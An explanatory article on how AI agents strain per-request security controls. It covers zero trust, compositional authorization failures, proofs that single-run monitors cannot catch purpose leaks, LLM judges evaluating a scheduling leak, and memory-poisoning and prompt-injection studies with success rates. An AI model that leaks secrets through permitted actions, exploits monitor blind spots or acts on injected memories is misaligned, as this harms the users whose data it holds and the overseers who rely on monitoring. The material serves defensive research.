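# Why AI agents strain transaction-based security: persistent sessions, delegated credentials and blast radius

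## What does transaction-based security check, and what does it assume?

Most software that protects a company's data checks one request at a time. When a browser, phone or another program sends a request to a server, a series of controls inspects the request and allows or blocks it. "Transaction-based security" is a descriptive label for these controls, not the name of a formal standard. A transaction here means one request and its response, unlike a database transaction, which is a group of updates that a database carries out together or not at all.

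AI agents strain this arrangement. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. It may send dozens of requests to several systems during one job, and what it reads in one step affects what it does in the next. Each request can look permitted even when the job as a whole does harm. What the existing controls check determines how much of this problem is new and how much is an old problem that agents make worse.

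### One request, from login to log

An employee on the support desk of an online shop wants to open a customer's record. She first logs in with a password and a code from her phone. This step is authentication, which establishes who is making a request. The login service then issues an access token, a signed string that her browser attaches to every later request so that she does not have to log in again. Authorization is a separate check that determines what an identified person may do. Her token can prove that she works on the support desk without giving her the right to open the payroll file.

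Her request goes next to an API gateway. An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands that a service accepts from other programs, and the gateway is the shared entrance to many such services. As NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in its 2025 guidelines for protecting APIs, the gateway matches the request to the command it calls, applies the policy for that command and forwards the request to the right service. Somewhere along this path a control must verify the token's signature and expiry date. NIST also wants two identities checked on every call, the program that sends it and the person or service account behind that program. Authorization then depends on both whether the program may use the command and whether the user may perform the requested action on that particular record.

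After the identity check, a validation step compares the request's content with the API's published definition, which might require a "name" field holding fewer than 100 characters. A name can meet that rule and still be an attack, such as a fragment of database code entered in the hope that the server will run it. A web application firewall looks for such attacks by comparing requests with the signatures of known ones. NIST considers these firewalls a good first step but largely ineffective against novel attacks.

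NIST's rule is to authenticate first, then authorize, and only then validate, because error messages leak information. For example, a stranger who sees that a name is "already in use" learns that the account exists. General-purpose filters can run earlier because their error messages reveal nothing about the business.

On the way back, a data-loss check scans the response for material that should not leave, such as card numbers or health records, using anything from word lists to machine learning. Some organizations also authorize each field of a response separately, so a record with five fields needs six decisions instead of one. NIST notes that usually only sophisticated organizations do this, in their highest-risk systems. Finally, a log entry records at least the time, the client, the command and whether the request succeeded.

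Hardly any of these checks require knowing what the employee did a minute earlier. HTTP, the web's own protocol, encourages this approach. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines it as stateless, which means that a server can handle each request without regard to any sequence of steps it belongs to. Any server in a large pool can therefore answer any request, and the controls can stay fast. But the checks don't take purpose into account. An employee might open a customer's record because the customer has called to complain or because he is her former husband, and the same request would pass the same checks. Companies have always relied on training, discipline and occasional log reviews to cover that gap.

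### From the network perimeter to zero trust

Checking every request was a reform of an older model, in which companies for decades put a firewall around the office network and largely trusted whatever was inside it. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) gives the standard objection that the internal network lies more or less open once an attacker breaches the perimeter, and that mobile and cloud computing make the perimeter hard to draw. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, the reference document since August 2020, compares the old model to an airport, where security staff screen each passenger once and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted.

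The same document traces the alternative to several sources. The US Defense Department and its information systems agency worked on a design called "black core", which shifted the focus from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicized the limits of trusting a machine because of its network location. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust" for the approach of not granting access just because a request comes from inside the network.

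Google's BeyondCorp is the best-known early case. Ward and Beyer describe Google removing its privileged internal network and moving its applications onto the open internet, so access could no longer depend on location. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains the proxy that made this work, which employees had to pass through to reach internal web applications. The proxy identifies the user and the device, applies coarse company-wide rules (such as barring poorly secured devices from submitting source code) and logs the request. It leaves finer rules, such as whether user A may modify resource B, to the application behind it. Having one checkpoint helped in emergencies. When Google faced an unpatched flaw in plugins shipped with its Chrome browser, it wrote a single rule that sent outdated browsers to an update page and took effect across the company within 30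 minutes.

Transaction-based security emphasizes checking each request, but real deployments have long made exceptions for speed. NIST's definition of zero trust refers to "least privilege per-request access decisions", where least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. Yet one of the document's own tenets grants access per session, a series of interactions that share state, and accepts that trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". Cittadini and colleagues report that for remote desktop connections, where delay is especially annoying, Google's proxy checks the rules when a session starts and does not intervene afterward.

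### Controls that already keep state

Security tools already had a good deal of memory before agents came along. A stateful firewall, standard equipment for decades, keeps a table of open connections and admits a packet only if it belongs to one of them. Login systems lock an account after repeated failures. Rate limits count each user's requests over a short window; NIST's API guidelines give the example of 83 requests per user in five minutes. Bot detection analyzes usage patterns over time to identify automated scripts disguised as customers.

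The most ambitious older controls score behaviour. NIST's zero trust document distinguishes a "singular" algorithm, which evaluates each request without the user's history, from a "contextual" one, which takes recent history into account. Its example is a human resources clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If requests from her account suddenly exceed 100, a contextual algorithm can raise an alert. A singular algorithm may miss the change because each request is permitted on its own. NIST prefers contextual algorithms but notes that an organization's infrastructure may not support them. In NIST's draft practice guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), access depends partly on whether the user's behaviour is consistent, and risk assessment continues after access begins.

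NIST was recommending history-aware security well before agents became common. These controls mostly keep counts, times, places and habits, tied to one user or one connection. They can register that an account read 100 records, but they generally hold nothing about what the records contained, why the user wanted them, or where the contents went next. NIST's API guidelines partly address the last gap with an advanced control that labels fields by type, such as payment data, and blocks their flow into systems not approved to hold them. This depends on developers labelling every field of every API, and NIST says that most organizations have gaps even in their list of which APIs they run.

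Behaviour scores also depend on a stable baseline of normal behaviour. An agent working through a queue of complaints might legitimately open 100 customer records in a morning. A threshold set for a human clerk would repeatedly flag this activity, and one loose enough to allow it might also miss a thief.

### What an agent is, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. One turn of this loop runs as follows.

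1. The harness assembles the context, the text the model works from: standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to a tool or service, such as "look up customer 4417".
3. The harness carries out the call, using a credential (a key or token that proves identity or authority to the service).
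4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or when the harness stops it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes the same alternation between "thinking" in text and requests to outside tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, adds two common parts. Memory can carry information beyond a single run, and triggers are conditions that start the agent without anyone typing a request.

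Suppose the online shop now gives its support desk an agent of this kind. It can read tickets, look up customer records, send email and ask a second agent, which has access to the payment system, to issue refunds. A customer submits a ticket saying the shop charged him twice for a kettle and asking for confirmation at a new email address. The support agent reads the ticket, looks up his record, finds two charges, asks the refund agent to refund one of them and sends the confirmation.

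Each of those steps reaches a service as an ordinary request with a valid credential and a well-formed body. The ticket system receives a read, the customer database a lookup, the payment service a refund, and the mail server a message. Only the agent's context shows how these requests are connected, and that the email address came from the ticket, which anybody could have written, rather than from the customer's record. If the ticket were false or contained a prompt injection (text placed in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction), the requests might look much the same.

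The five countries' agencies describe a similar, hypothetical case. An organization deploys an agent to sort support tickets, connects a third-party scheduling component without a proper review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions, and the attacker reaches sensitive account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. One of the failures is that the account functions did not require verification of each request, as the agencies say they should have. Part of the trouble with agents therefore comes from organizations doing too little transaction-based security.

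### Four assumptions under pressure

The argument that agents break the older model comes largely from people with something to sell. David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, argues in his SC Media column *AI agents have broken the security perimeter* that controls built around requests and logins miss what happens several steps later. He supports this with plausible workflows, including one with a support agent much like the shop's, but gives no incidents or measurements. South's paper acknowledges support from WorkOS, which sells login and identity software. *Beyond Zero*, by Valente and Zalewski (2026) of Google's parent company, introduces the company's successor to BeyondCorp. These commercial interests don't make the arguments wrong, and Google is at least criticizing its own earlier design. The government agencies, which have no product in the market, agree that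 agents bring new risks but want organizations to manage them within existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

Valente and Zalewski list three assumptions behind BeyondCorp: that users are human, that they act at human speed, and that the application is the right boundary for trust. Checking each request separately adds a fourth assumption, that each request makes sense on its own. AI agents weaken some of these assumptions more than others.

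Companies have run unattended overnight jobs for as long as they have had computers, so it was never strictly true that a person starts each action. NIST's API guidelines deal with such a job by giving it a service account with its own permissions. But an overnight job runs the same fixed code every night, and someone could read that code before approving it. According to South, a click on a button or menu is a clear, auditable sign of what the user wanted, whereas an agent has to work that out from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. When the shop's agent requests a refund, the nearest human act may be a complaint from a customer, who has no authority over refunds.

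Speed is partly an old problem too. Many APIs exist to serve scripts, and NIST points out that testing whether the caller is human makes no sense for these. Speed is a newer problem in systems that companies built for employees, where people's slowness was an unplanned safeguard because colleagues had time to notice someone copying customer records by hand. Valente and Zalewski write that Google's infrastructure is under strain from authorizing tens of millions of concurrent machine actions per second. Few other companies will face that volume, but the agencies' more modest warning, that agents can outpace the people monitoring them, applies even to a company with one agent and a supervisor who reads its log once a week.

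The assumption that each request can be understood alone is weaker still. NIST warned in 2020 that an attack may escape a singular algorithm, which evaluates each request on its own, if the attack stays within the user's allowed role. Agents increase this risk because they normally work through long chains of permitted steps. There is also a formal proof that per-action checks, which allow or block one tool call without reference to the others, do not compose, so a sequence can pass every check and still break a rule about the whole sequence.

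Transaction-based security also assumes that the application is the boundary of trust. The shop's agent works across four systems, usually with authority that a person has delegated to it through a standard such as OAuth. Under NIST's rules, permission to use one resource does not automatically grant access to another, and the agent complies because it has a separate permission for each. But it also carries data between systems. When it copies a customer's home address from the database into an outgoing email, the transfer happens in the agent's context, between two permitted requests. A data-loss check on the mail server might recognize a card number, but a home address looks the same whether the email is going to the person who lives there or to a stranger who wrote to the shop.

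## Can a series of permitted actions add up to a forbidden one?

A series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. In a simple case, the online shop forbids its support agent to email an unverified address once it has opened a customer record. Checks that examine each action separately would allow both steps, but a monitor could catch the violation just by tracking whether the agent has already opened a record. It is less obvious whether even a monitor that tracked every action could miss some forbidden outcomes.

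Pandey, Jain and colleagues at the universities of Warwick and Hertfordshire prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) that a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. They define a compositional authorization failure as a case where every action passes its own check but the result violates a policy about what the user authorized overall. The violation may occur within a single run, meaning everything the agent does on one task from start to finish, or only when two runs are combined. Neither kind requires a hacked agent, because an agent with a legitimate purpose can violate the policy through the way it combines permitted actions.

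The policy has five parts. The agent's actions must stay within the user's task, and what it discloses may depend only on information that the task's purpose covers. Its outputs must not draw on untrusted sources in forbidden ways. Its disclosures must stay within the user's consent, both individually and in total, and it must recheck any delegated authority before using it. A monitor with access to one complete run can enforce all of these rules, except the one about purpose when forbidden information shapes a message without appearing in it.

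### What one run's history can reveal

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a single run of a program and halt it before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. One of his examples is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a "file read" state when the program reads a file. From then on, it rejects any attempt to send. Rules like this are safety properties, meaning that every violation happens at an identifiable step and nothing the program does later can undo it. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

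He also showed that two such monitors running together enforce both of their rules. But per-action checks don't include a rule about the whole run, so adding more of them does not enforce one.

Pandey and colleagues sort failures into eight classes by what a monitor needs to catch them. Each monitor in the table keeps all the records kept by the monitors above it.

| What goes wrong | What the monitor must add to catch it |
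|---|---|
| An action falls outside the user's task | An approximation of the user's intent |
| The agent uses data against its purpose label | Purpose labels on the data |
| An output draws on a forbidden source | A record of where each piece of data came from |
| A single disclosure exceeds the user's consent | The consent that applies to each action |
| The agent uses delegated authority without a fresh check | The current state of each delegation |
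| Several permitted disclosures together exceed the user's consent | A running total of disclosures |
| Labelled data flows into an output where it does not belong | A view of data moving between systems |
| A disclosure depends on information outside its purpose, though no labelled data leaves | A second run for comparison |

So a monitor that follows one run can cover seven of the eight classes. To cover labelled data, it has to be stricter than the rule requires, so it also blocks some harmless messages. The researchers checked the whole scheme with AL-SYNTH, a program that uses a logic solver, not a language model, to search for the shortest failure that a given monitor would miss. Exhaustive enumeration agreed with the solver on all 72 combinations of monitor and failure class. This is good evidence that the search works on the small workflow models in the test, but it is no evidence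 that those models resemble a real office.

They then placed six existing guardrails on the ladder and judged that asking a person to approve each tool call covers none of the eight classes. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's task, covers one, RTBAS three, CaMeL five, and Fides and SAFEFLOW seven each. The researchers scored the published designs without running any of them and gave each the most credit its design could support, so a bug could make the real coverage worse. They call the scoring charitable, but the zero for human approval looks harsh. They assumed that the approver has nothing to go on except the current action, but the person who clicks "approve" usually knows what she asked the agent to do.

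Cumulative disclosure shows most clearly why a guard should remember earlier actions. Pandey and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible but the total could exceed what the user had consented to. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, no measurable improvement. A guard that kept a running total and refused disclosures beyond the limit reduced failures to 0 in 60, and it blocked nothing in two further sets of 60 harmless runs.

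The guard was almost certain to record zero failures, because it enforced the same limit that defined a failure. The purpose check's poor result is more informative, since a careful designer might well start by comparing each action with the task. Gemma-4, a Google model, never went over the limit even without a guard, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

A running total works when someone knows in advance what to count, but often harmless facts combine into a sensitive one. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, calls this composition, as distinct from inference, where a single answer is enough to deduce the secret. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios to measure composition. They split a company's data into tables and had a separate agent answer questions about each one. One table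 might match customer numbers to names, another list purchases, and a third hold insurance claims. An attacker who queries all three can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, has no diagnosed heart condition, and is presumably worried about his heart.

The attacking model received a correct plan in every scenario, so the results estimate what a well-prepared attacker could obtain. When the defending agents knew which combinations were sensitive but had no record of past queries, GPT-5 stopped 75.9% of the attacks. With that record, it stopped 92.1% and answered harmless requests about as often as before. The record did little for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 33.7% to 39.1%, and Qwen3-32B got slightly worse, from 35.8% to 29.8%. A record of past queries evidently helps only if the model works out what the answers reveal together. These are 2025 models,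 and their successors may well do better.

Patil and colleagues also had the defenders pool their histories and vote, with a single vote enough to block an answer. All three models then stopped between 86% and 90% of attacks. Pooling probably doesn't explain all of this, because Qwen3-32B stopped 97.1% without it by voting several times on its own under the same veto rule. However, it then completed only 57.4% of harmless requests, compared with 70.2% with pooled histories.

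A compromise between counting and judging is to set a budget for estimated risk. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose such a system in *MNC*. Each message between agents uses up some of the budget, depending on how much it adds to the estimated chance of exposing a secret. They tested each budget on 600 runs with three small models. A tenfold increase in the budget raised task success from 42% to 57%. Reading internal messages made an attacker's guesses at the secret more accurate by 1.2 percentage points under the smaller budget and 4.8 under the larger one. Doubling the larger budget leaked more and completed no more tasks. The right setting therefore depends on how much harm a leak would do, and the scheme depends on the risk estimate being roughly right.

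It is less clear how often secrets leak gradually in practice. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examined 970 runs of multi-agent systems over as many as 20 turns. Excluding tool calls and memory writes, it recorded 311 first-time disclosures of a protected value, 188 of them between the first and third turns. The paper reports no evidence of sustained accumulation. These figures suggest that a company worried about outright disclosure should examine the first few exchanges before it invests in checking long histories. But the count covers only protected values that were disclosed, so it is weaker evidence about harmless facts that reveal a secret only when combined.

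### The same free slots, a different offer

Even a complete history does not help with the remaining class of failure. In Pandey and colleagues' running example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week and allows it to share her free/busy availability. The assistant can read her whole calendar, including what each appointment is for.

In two versions of that week, slots 10 and 11 are free and the same other slot is busy. The agent offers slot 10 to the team if the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if it holds a confidential interview. The steps are otherwise the same: the agent collects the calendar entries, aggregates them, and reports a time.

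Neither message mentions an interview, and each offers a slot that is free. But the user agreed to share only whether she was busy, not why. A colleague who has noticed the agent's habits could learn something about the interview from an offer of slot 11. The habit might be innocent, such as leaving a gap after an interview, or it might come from an instruction that an attacker planted in a calendar entry. A guard that checks each action separately cannot distinguish these two causes.

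Pandey and colleagues state the purpose rule as a condition on a set of runs, $S$:

$$\forall t,t' \in S:\quad \mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t')\ \wedge\ D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t'))\ \Rightarrow\ \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are any two runs in the set. The other symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathrm{low}(t)$ is the ordinary input, including the request and its declared purpose.
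- $\mathrm{hi}(t)$ is the sensitive context that the agent can read, in this case the full calendar.
- $D$ reduces that context to the part that the purpose covers, which here is whether each slot is free.
- $\mathrm{obs}(t)$ is what the agent discloses.
- $\alpha$ keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy: the slots on offer, any reason or label attached to them, the level of detail and the recipient.

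The condition requires that two runs starting from the same request and the same authorized information disclose the same thing. The two calendar runs have the same request and the same free slots, but one discloses slot 10 and the other slot 11. Something outside the authorized information must have caused the difference, so the pair violates the condition.

Other formal work on agents defines leaks similarly. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) defines a leak as a pair of runs in which the untrusted content is the same but the requests an attacker can observe differ. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an agent with access to an account number has to summarise an email. A prompt injection in the email makes the agent fetch a web resource using that number, so two different account numbers produce two different fetches. This leak is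 easier to catch than the one in the calendar example because the account number itself leaves the system, and a monitor that has labelled it as secret can track it. In the calendar example, the agent sends only the number of a free slot, which it has permission to share.

### Why a single-run monitor misses it

The theory behind this result predates AI agents. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of rule. A trace is the record of one run, and a trace property is a rule that each run passes or fails by itself. A hyperproperty is a rule about a whole set of runs. One of the paper's examples is a requirement that the mean response time over all runs stay below one second. Whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were, so nobody can tell from that run alone.

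Another of their examples is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated in 1982. It requires that the actions of users with high security clearances not affect what users with low clearances can observe. The purpose condition is a relaxed version that lets the free/busy view affect the output but no other sensitive information. It is a 2-safety property, meaning that two finite runs are enough to demonstrate any violation.

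The proof that a single-run monitor cannot help takes four steps.

1. The condition compares every pair of runs in a set. Take a set that contains just one run, $t$. The only comparison available is between $t$ and itself.
2. A run always discloses the same thing as itself, so the condition holds. This is true of every possible run, including the one that offers slot 10 and the one that offers slot 11.
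3. An alarm about something that satisfies the rule is a false alarm. A single-run monitor has to decide about one run at a time, and every run by itself satisfies the rule, so any alarm it raises is false.
4. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore never raises an alarm at all, and it detects no violation.

A single-run monitor that catches a purpose violation must therefore also flag some compliant run. This holds however capable the monitor is and however much of the run it records. The paper's title refers to per-action authorization, but the theorem also covers a stateful monitor with perfect memory.

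The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definitions. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that it is built from classical ideas, and Schneider had already observed that monitors of this kind cannot enforce rules about information flow. The newer paper adds the application to agents and an exact account of when monitoring single runs cannot enforce the purpose rule.

The theorem also relies on a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the agent's written reasoning stated that it was avoiding slot 10 because of the confidential interview. A reviewer could sensibly stop the run on that evidence, but her alarm would formally count as false because the run by itself satisfies the condition. The theorem also sets no minimum rate of false alarms, so it doesn't rule out a monitor that wrongly flags one run in ten thousand, which most companies would be very happy with. The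 proof rules out perfect monitoring from a single run, but single-run monitoring may still be useful for this class.

Randomness complicates this condition because a language model can produce different offers from the same calendar by chance. An agent that tosses a coin between slots 10 and 11 reveals nothing about the interview, but two of its runs can still break the condition as written. The sensible requirement for such an agent is that the hidden reason should not change the probability of each offer. Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor can determine from one observed run whether an agent meets this requirement, because an agent that tosses a coin and an agent that leaks could both have offered slot 11. Comparing many runs gives statistical evidence, but no finite number of runs is conclusive for every possible agent.

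### Nine models judge the scheduling case

To see the gap in practice, Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the scheduling case one action at a time. Eight were hosted models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the ninth ran on a local machine. Each model judged ten variants of the case, three times each. The variants differed in the slots, the hidden reason, the wording of the task and the order of the two runs.

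Eight of the nine judges never blocked the violating case in 30 attempts. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it 3 times, but it also blocked 1 of 30 attempts at a harmless version in which both weeks led to the same offer, so it was probably just being cautious about individual steps. All nine blocked an obvious violation, in which an injected instruction told the agent to forward material to an outsider, in all 30 attempts, so they were not approving everything. When the same models received both scheduling runs side by side, eight flagged the violation in all 30 attempts, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

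Each action was acceptable on the information the judges had, as the theorem implies, so the zeros don't show negligence. The results for paired runs are harder to interpret because Pandey and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for judges with access to both runs. A judge that objected to every pair with different offers would also have scored 30 out of 30, but it would have flagged the harmless coin-tosser too. The experiment therefore shows that the second run contains the missing information, but not how reliably a model can use it.

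The researchers also rebuilt the scheduler in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. Their guard checked tool permissions, purpose labels, data origin and consent at every step, and it allowed all three steps in both weeks. Any guard with the same step-by-step design would have made the same decisions, so the researchers do not present this as a flaw in LangGraph.

None of this shows that agents actually leak secrets through their choice of meeting times, which Pandey and colleagues tested separately on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept the free/busy view fixed, varied only the hidden reason, and registered the experiment's design in advance. They found no leaks in 80 trials, which puts the leak rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. The model also passed ten trials with an injected instruction to forward a document and ten with a narrow limit on what it could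 share, though samples that small are compatible with failure rates of up to 26%.

An early analysis of the 80 trials raised a false alarm when it found a statistically significant signal that persisted across random seeds. When the researchers read the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one condition, a difference that didn't matter to the policy. In the formula, the mistake was in $\alpha$, and anyone who compares runs could make it.

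Pandey and colleagues conclude that safety in their tests came from the model's behaviour, since no monitor could have stopped a leak. They add that a later model may not behave as well. The worry is fair, but their evidence for it is thin so far. The tasks are synthetic, the tests of agent behaviour cover two families of open models and one version of Claude, and they name measurement on realistic workloads as the next step.

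### Catching the leak, or removing its cause

Pandey and colleagues list three options for a company that still wants to detect purpose violations: accept false alarms, audit the agent offline, or compare runs while the agent is in use.

The crudest way to accept false alarms is to block every outgoing message once the agent has read something outside its purpose. A scheduling assistant that had read the full calendar could then never propose a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduces Fides, rejects this kind of rule because it "would be too restrictive". Fides stops only direct flows of labelled data, and the paper acknowledges that an observer might still infer a limited amount from the agent's decisions, such as the order of its tool calls. A less restrictive approach than blocking every message would be to send only suspicious cases to a person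 for review. Whether that is practical depends on how many cases the monitor flags, which can't be determined from the theorem.

The researchers ran an offline audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6. In this kind of audit, the auditor runs the agent many times on calendars that are identical except for the hidden reason, then checks whether the offers differ. This doesn't delay users, but it yields only a statistical estimate for the model and tasks tested, and a company would have to repeat it whenever either changes.

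Comparing runs during use is technically possible. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) presents algorithms that check rules of this type on several runs, either in parallel or as they arrive one after another. Some agent defences already use related methods, although none of the six guardrails on the ladder does. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the same tool calls appear anyway, they probably came from a prompt injection. *AttriGuard* (2026) also replays runs, and it allows approximate matches because harmless randomness can change details such as the wording of a summary.

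Those two systems look for injected instructions. A purpose check would need a different second run, in which the calendar has the same free slots but another reason for the busy one. Someone must first decide exactly what the purpose covers, which Pandey and colleagues concede can take substantial human judgment, and then construct that alternative calendar. This is even harder for tools less structured than a calendar. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a guard on agents' tool calls, uses noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim to achieve it. It points out that comparing runs requires an adequate model of both, and that a tool's code does not necessarily reveal which inputs the agent will choose.

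Prevention looks more promising than any of these, at least for simple tasks. If the component that picks the meeting time receives only a list of free and busy slots, the reason for a busy slot cannot affect its choice. This applies least privilege and needs no monitor. *AgentSecBench* (2026) supports the general approach. In its tests of six kinds of defence on two Qwen3 models, the remaining risk was linked to whether the defence had removed unauthorized material before the model generated its answer. However, some designs require an extra run, and the agent can't put the withheld information to good use. A human assistant who knew about the interview, for example, might have left half an hour free after it.

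It matters which component loses access. Xu and colleagues describe a scheduler in which one agent has access to the reasons a user is busy and passes on only a chosen time or a short receipt. In 600 runs of their wider benchmark, restricting messages in this way cut the attacker's advantage from 32.6 to 3.5 percentage points and raised task success from 37% to 57%. But the agent with access to the reasons may still choose the time. The researchers' measure subtracts whatever an attacker could infer from the public result, so it would not detect a secret leaked through the chosen time.

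A company can also remove the agent's freedom to choose. Pandey and colleagues prove that monitoring one run at a time fails to enforce the purpose rule only if the permitted runs allow different disclosures from the same authorized information. Suppose the task requires the agent to offer the earliest free slot. If slots 10 and 11 are both free, offering slot 11 is an error, and an ordinary per-action check can catch it by consulting the free/busy list. Many office tasks would tolerate such a blunt rule, but others, such as drafting a reply to an angry customer, have too many acceptable answers for a rule of this kind to pick out one.

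## What changes when an agent carries context and approvals forward?

A monitor that follows one run has to identify where the run starts and stops. With agents this is difficult, because text from an old task can turn up in a new one, and a permission given in the morning may still work in the afternoon.

The language model keeps nothing between calls. An agent at step 9 can use what happened in step 2 only because the harness resends the text from step 2 to the model.

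In the shop's refund case, the new email address might arrive with the ticket at step 2 and determine who receives a message at step 9. An inspector who sees only the ticket or only the message would find nothing wrong.

The model cannot easily detect either. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model processes all its input as one sequence, with no structural division between instructions and data, and cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from. It may therefore fail to distinguish an address from the ticket from one in the customer database.

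Long jobs make this worse. When the context approaches its size limit, many harnesses have the model summarize it and continue from the summary. Dash and colleagues point out that these summarization prompts typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so a summary can include a claim from an untrusted source without recording where it came from.

### Tool calls without sessions

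The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has become more transaction-based. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, describes the version dated 28 July 2026 as the latest. The previous version let a server open a session and issue an identifier that every later request had to carry. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog lists the removal of these sessions and the opening handshake as major changes. Each request now carries what a server needs to process it, in line with HTTP's stateless design.

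Applications can still keep state. In their announcement, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol give the example of a shopping basket. One tool creates the basket and returns its identifier, and the model passes that identifier back when it adds an item. The maintainers consider this better than a hidden session because the model can reason about identifiers and combine them across tools. But it also puts more of the state in the context, next to whatever else the agent has read.

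SecurityWeek reports that the new version ends session hijacking, in which an attacker takes over another user's session. It also reports a warning from Akamai that predictable identifiers could let an attacker take over a running job or reach another customer's data. Akamai argues that developers are now entirely responsible for enforcing these boundaries. Akamai has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells security products, but the design supports it, because a server that accepts any valid basket number has to check who owns the basket.

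An inspector still can't tell from a self-contained request why the agent sent it. The new version does standardize the names of trace identifiers, which investigators can use afterwards to link a job's requests in the logs.

### Memory that outlives the session

Many agents also store text for later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. When a session ends, a memory system processes the record and saves parts of it. Before the next session, it retrieves items that seem relevant and places them ahead of the new request, so the new context already contains material from earlier sessions.

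Dash and colleagues identify four ways text gets into this store. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, apply a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, summarize a long context, or turn a finished job into a reusable procedure. A filter for prompt injection looks mainly for text that resembles a command, so it is likely to miss a false fact that only looks relevant. Across the two agent systems they tested, the attacks succeeded about half the time on average, and more often against the agent that wrote and read memory more freely.

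Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, separated the stages of such an attack. They added text to ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, that was meant to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. They tested 700 combinations of document and false memory on six models. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For false memories meant to change an agent's actions, the rate ranged from 6.5% for Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4.

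A stored false memory affects an agent only if it is retrieved later. When a later request was on a related subject, a separate model that selected memories retrieved the false one at least 90% of the time. In agent tasks, the six models then acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. On unrelated requests, retrieval fell to between 3% and 18%. From start to finish, the attacks on agent tasks succeeded in 3% to 66% of related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks best, mainly because it seldom stored the false memory. When the memory was in its context, the model still acted on it 60% of the time, which suggests that the best time to stop the attack is when the memory is being written.

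Pulipaka and colleagues had mixed results when they used instructions to try to stop models from saving false preferences and beliefs. With a simple warning, GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6% of them. A warning refined by automated search cut the rate to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for Kimi-K2.6, but when the researchers redesigned the attack with knowledge of the defence, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%. Marking outside text as untrusted, combined with a warning, held the rate to about 3% for Kimi-K2.6 but left it above 50% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The researchers also reproduced 24 of 25 attacks on the public websites of both ChatGPT and Claude. They chose the 25 from attacks that had already worked, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but doesn't measure how common it is.

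Yang and colleagues added one malicious passage to a single tool result in an agent's first session, then gave the agent ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for up to 34 more sessions. They compared five open-source memory systems, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. In 15–46% of runs, the untuned passage made the agent do what the attacker intended in at least one later session. Tuning the passage to each memory system raised the range to 30–71%.

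With A-MEM, the worst-affected system, the tuned passage worked in 19% of runs during the session where the agent first read it, and in 71% during a later session. The difference is partly because each run has one first session and several later ones. Even so, a company that reviewed only the session with the malicious text would have seen no harmful action in most runs. The passage also spread, because an agent that acted on it could leave a record of that action in memory, so deleting the original entry might not be enough.

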